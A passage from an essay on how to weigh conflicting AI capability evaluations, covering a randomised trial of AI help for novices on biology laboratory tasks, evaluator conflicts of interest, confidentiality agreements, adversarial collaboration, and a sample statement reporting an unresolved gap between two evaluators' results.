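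If the odds ratio of 4.16 had carried over to the laboratory, about 17 of the 77 people with AI would have completed the core tasks. Only 4 did, and a success rate of 17 in 77 lies outside the trial's interval. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the gains on digital tasks did not fully transfer, but it is poor evidence that AI gave no help, because it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and far fewer people finished. An analysis pooling all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold benefit, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after the trial, so it should carry less weight than the main result.

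The choice of models probably doesn't explain the difference, because both studies gave people leading models from mid-2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. The difference more likely comes from what each study measured. A novice can copy a correct answer from a chatbot but has to carry out a laboratory technique by hand. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Skill with AI may also matter, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience in writing prompts or evaluating models. Even so, models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. Zhang and colleagues say it is an open question whether their results transfer to laboratory work.

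AISI says that in its internal studies, novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. In the trial, however, heavier use did not predict success on the one task where Hong and colleagues checked. AISI's trends report also doesn't compare its novices with a group that had no AI. Without that comparison, a novice's success can show that a person with AI can do the task, but not that the AI made the difference, because some people may succeed without it, as five did in the trial.

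Neither study is a good guide to the worst case. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result that way, and both studies tested models that are now more than a year old. The author who wrote for METR thinks the trial justifies somewhat lower estimates of current risk, but he would not base policy on the trial alone. He also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial proves they are needed, because they can take months to develop. When the possible loss is as large as an epidemic, a probability far below 5% would justify safeguards, and neither study can lower the estimate enough to rule them out.

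### Who should adjudicate

Everyone with enough access to settle these disputes has some interest in the outcome. Developers want high scores for useful abilities and reassuring ones for risk. CAISI publishes ratings of Chinese models and belongs to a government that competes with China in AI. AISI needs developers' cooperation to test their models with the classifiers off. These interests are a reason to prefer a result that someone with different interests has checked, though they don't show that any of the results are biased.

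METR is independent of the developers, but it evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve its post. METR says both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that the review didn't change its conclusions or tone. OpenAI still had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Outsiders would never see a report blocked under such an agreement. A contract could reduce this problem by letting the evaluator announce that it finished an evaluation and that the developer refused permission to publish.

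Good design can protect a study's result even when the people involved have a stake in it. One funder of the laboratory trial, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body whose members include the developers of the models in the trial. It also had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. But it would have been hard for anyone to steer the result, because the researchers registered the main outcome in advance, an independent statistician assigned people to groups, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

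In an *adversarial collaboration*, the disputing parties design the test together. A and B would agree on the exact quantity to measure, and each would write down which result would change its mind. A third party would then run the systems and publish the outcome regardless. Either side could object to a task before the runs but not afterwards. This works badly if the parties disagree about what counts as success, and it may take too long to finish before a launch.

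A smaller step is to exchange predictions. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes how experts and experienced forecasters estimated biological risk around the time of the laboratory trial. Their estimates fell within a notably narrower range after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. This shows that evidence and discussion can narrow a dispute without fully resolving it, though agreement doesn't make the forecasts right.

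### How to state an unresolved conflict

A short public statement can keep a dispute open without leaving readers to guess what is known. Suppose A and B reproduced their original results, but the developer retired the checkpoint when they had run only 100 of B's tasks with both harnesses. They could publish this:

> Evaluators A and B still disagree about this model's success rate. A measured 78% on its own 500 tasks (95% interval 74% to 82%), and B measured 61% on a different 500 (57% to 65%). Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap if the tasks are independent. Both evaluators tested the same checkpoint through the same host, with the same reasoning effort, safeguards and scoring rule, but they used different harnesses and tasks. On a random sample of 100 of B's tasks, A's harness scored 12 points higher than B's (4 to 20 points). A and B both think, with about 75% confidence, that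 the harness accounts for more than half of the gap. They do not know how much the tasks contribute, or whether the harness matters as much on A's tasks. Running both harnesses on all 1,000 tasks would settle the question, but the developer has retired the checkpoint, so this would require renewed access. The same test on the model's successor would show only whether the harness matters for that model. Until the question is settled, it is better to quote both results, each with its harness and task set, than to average them.
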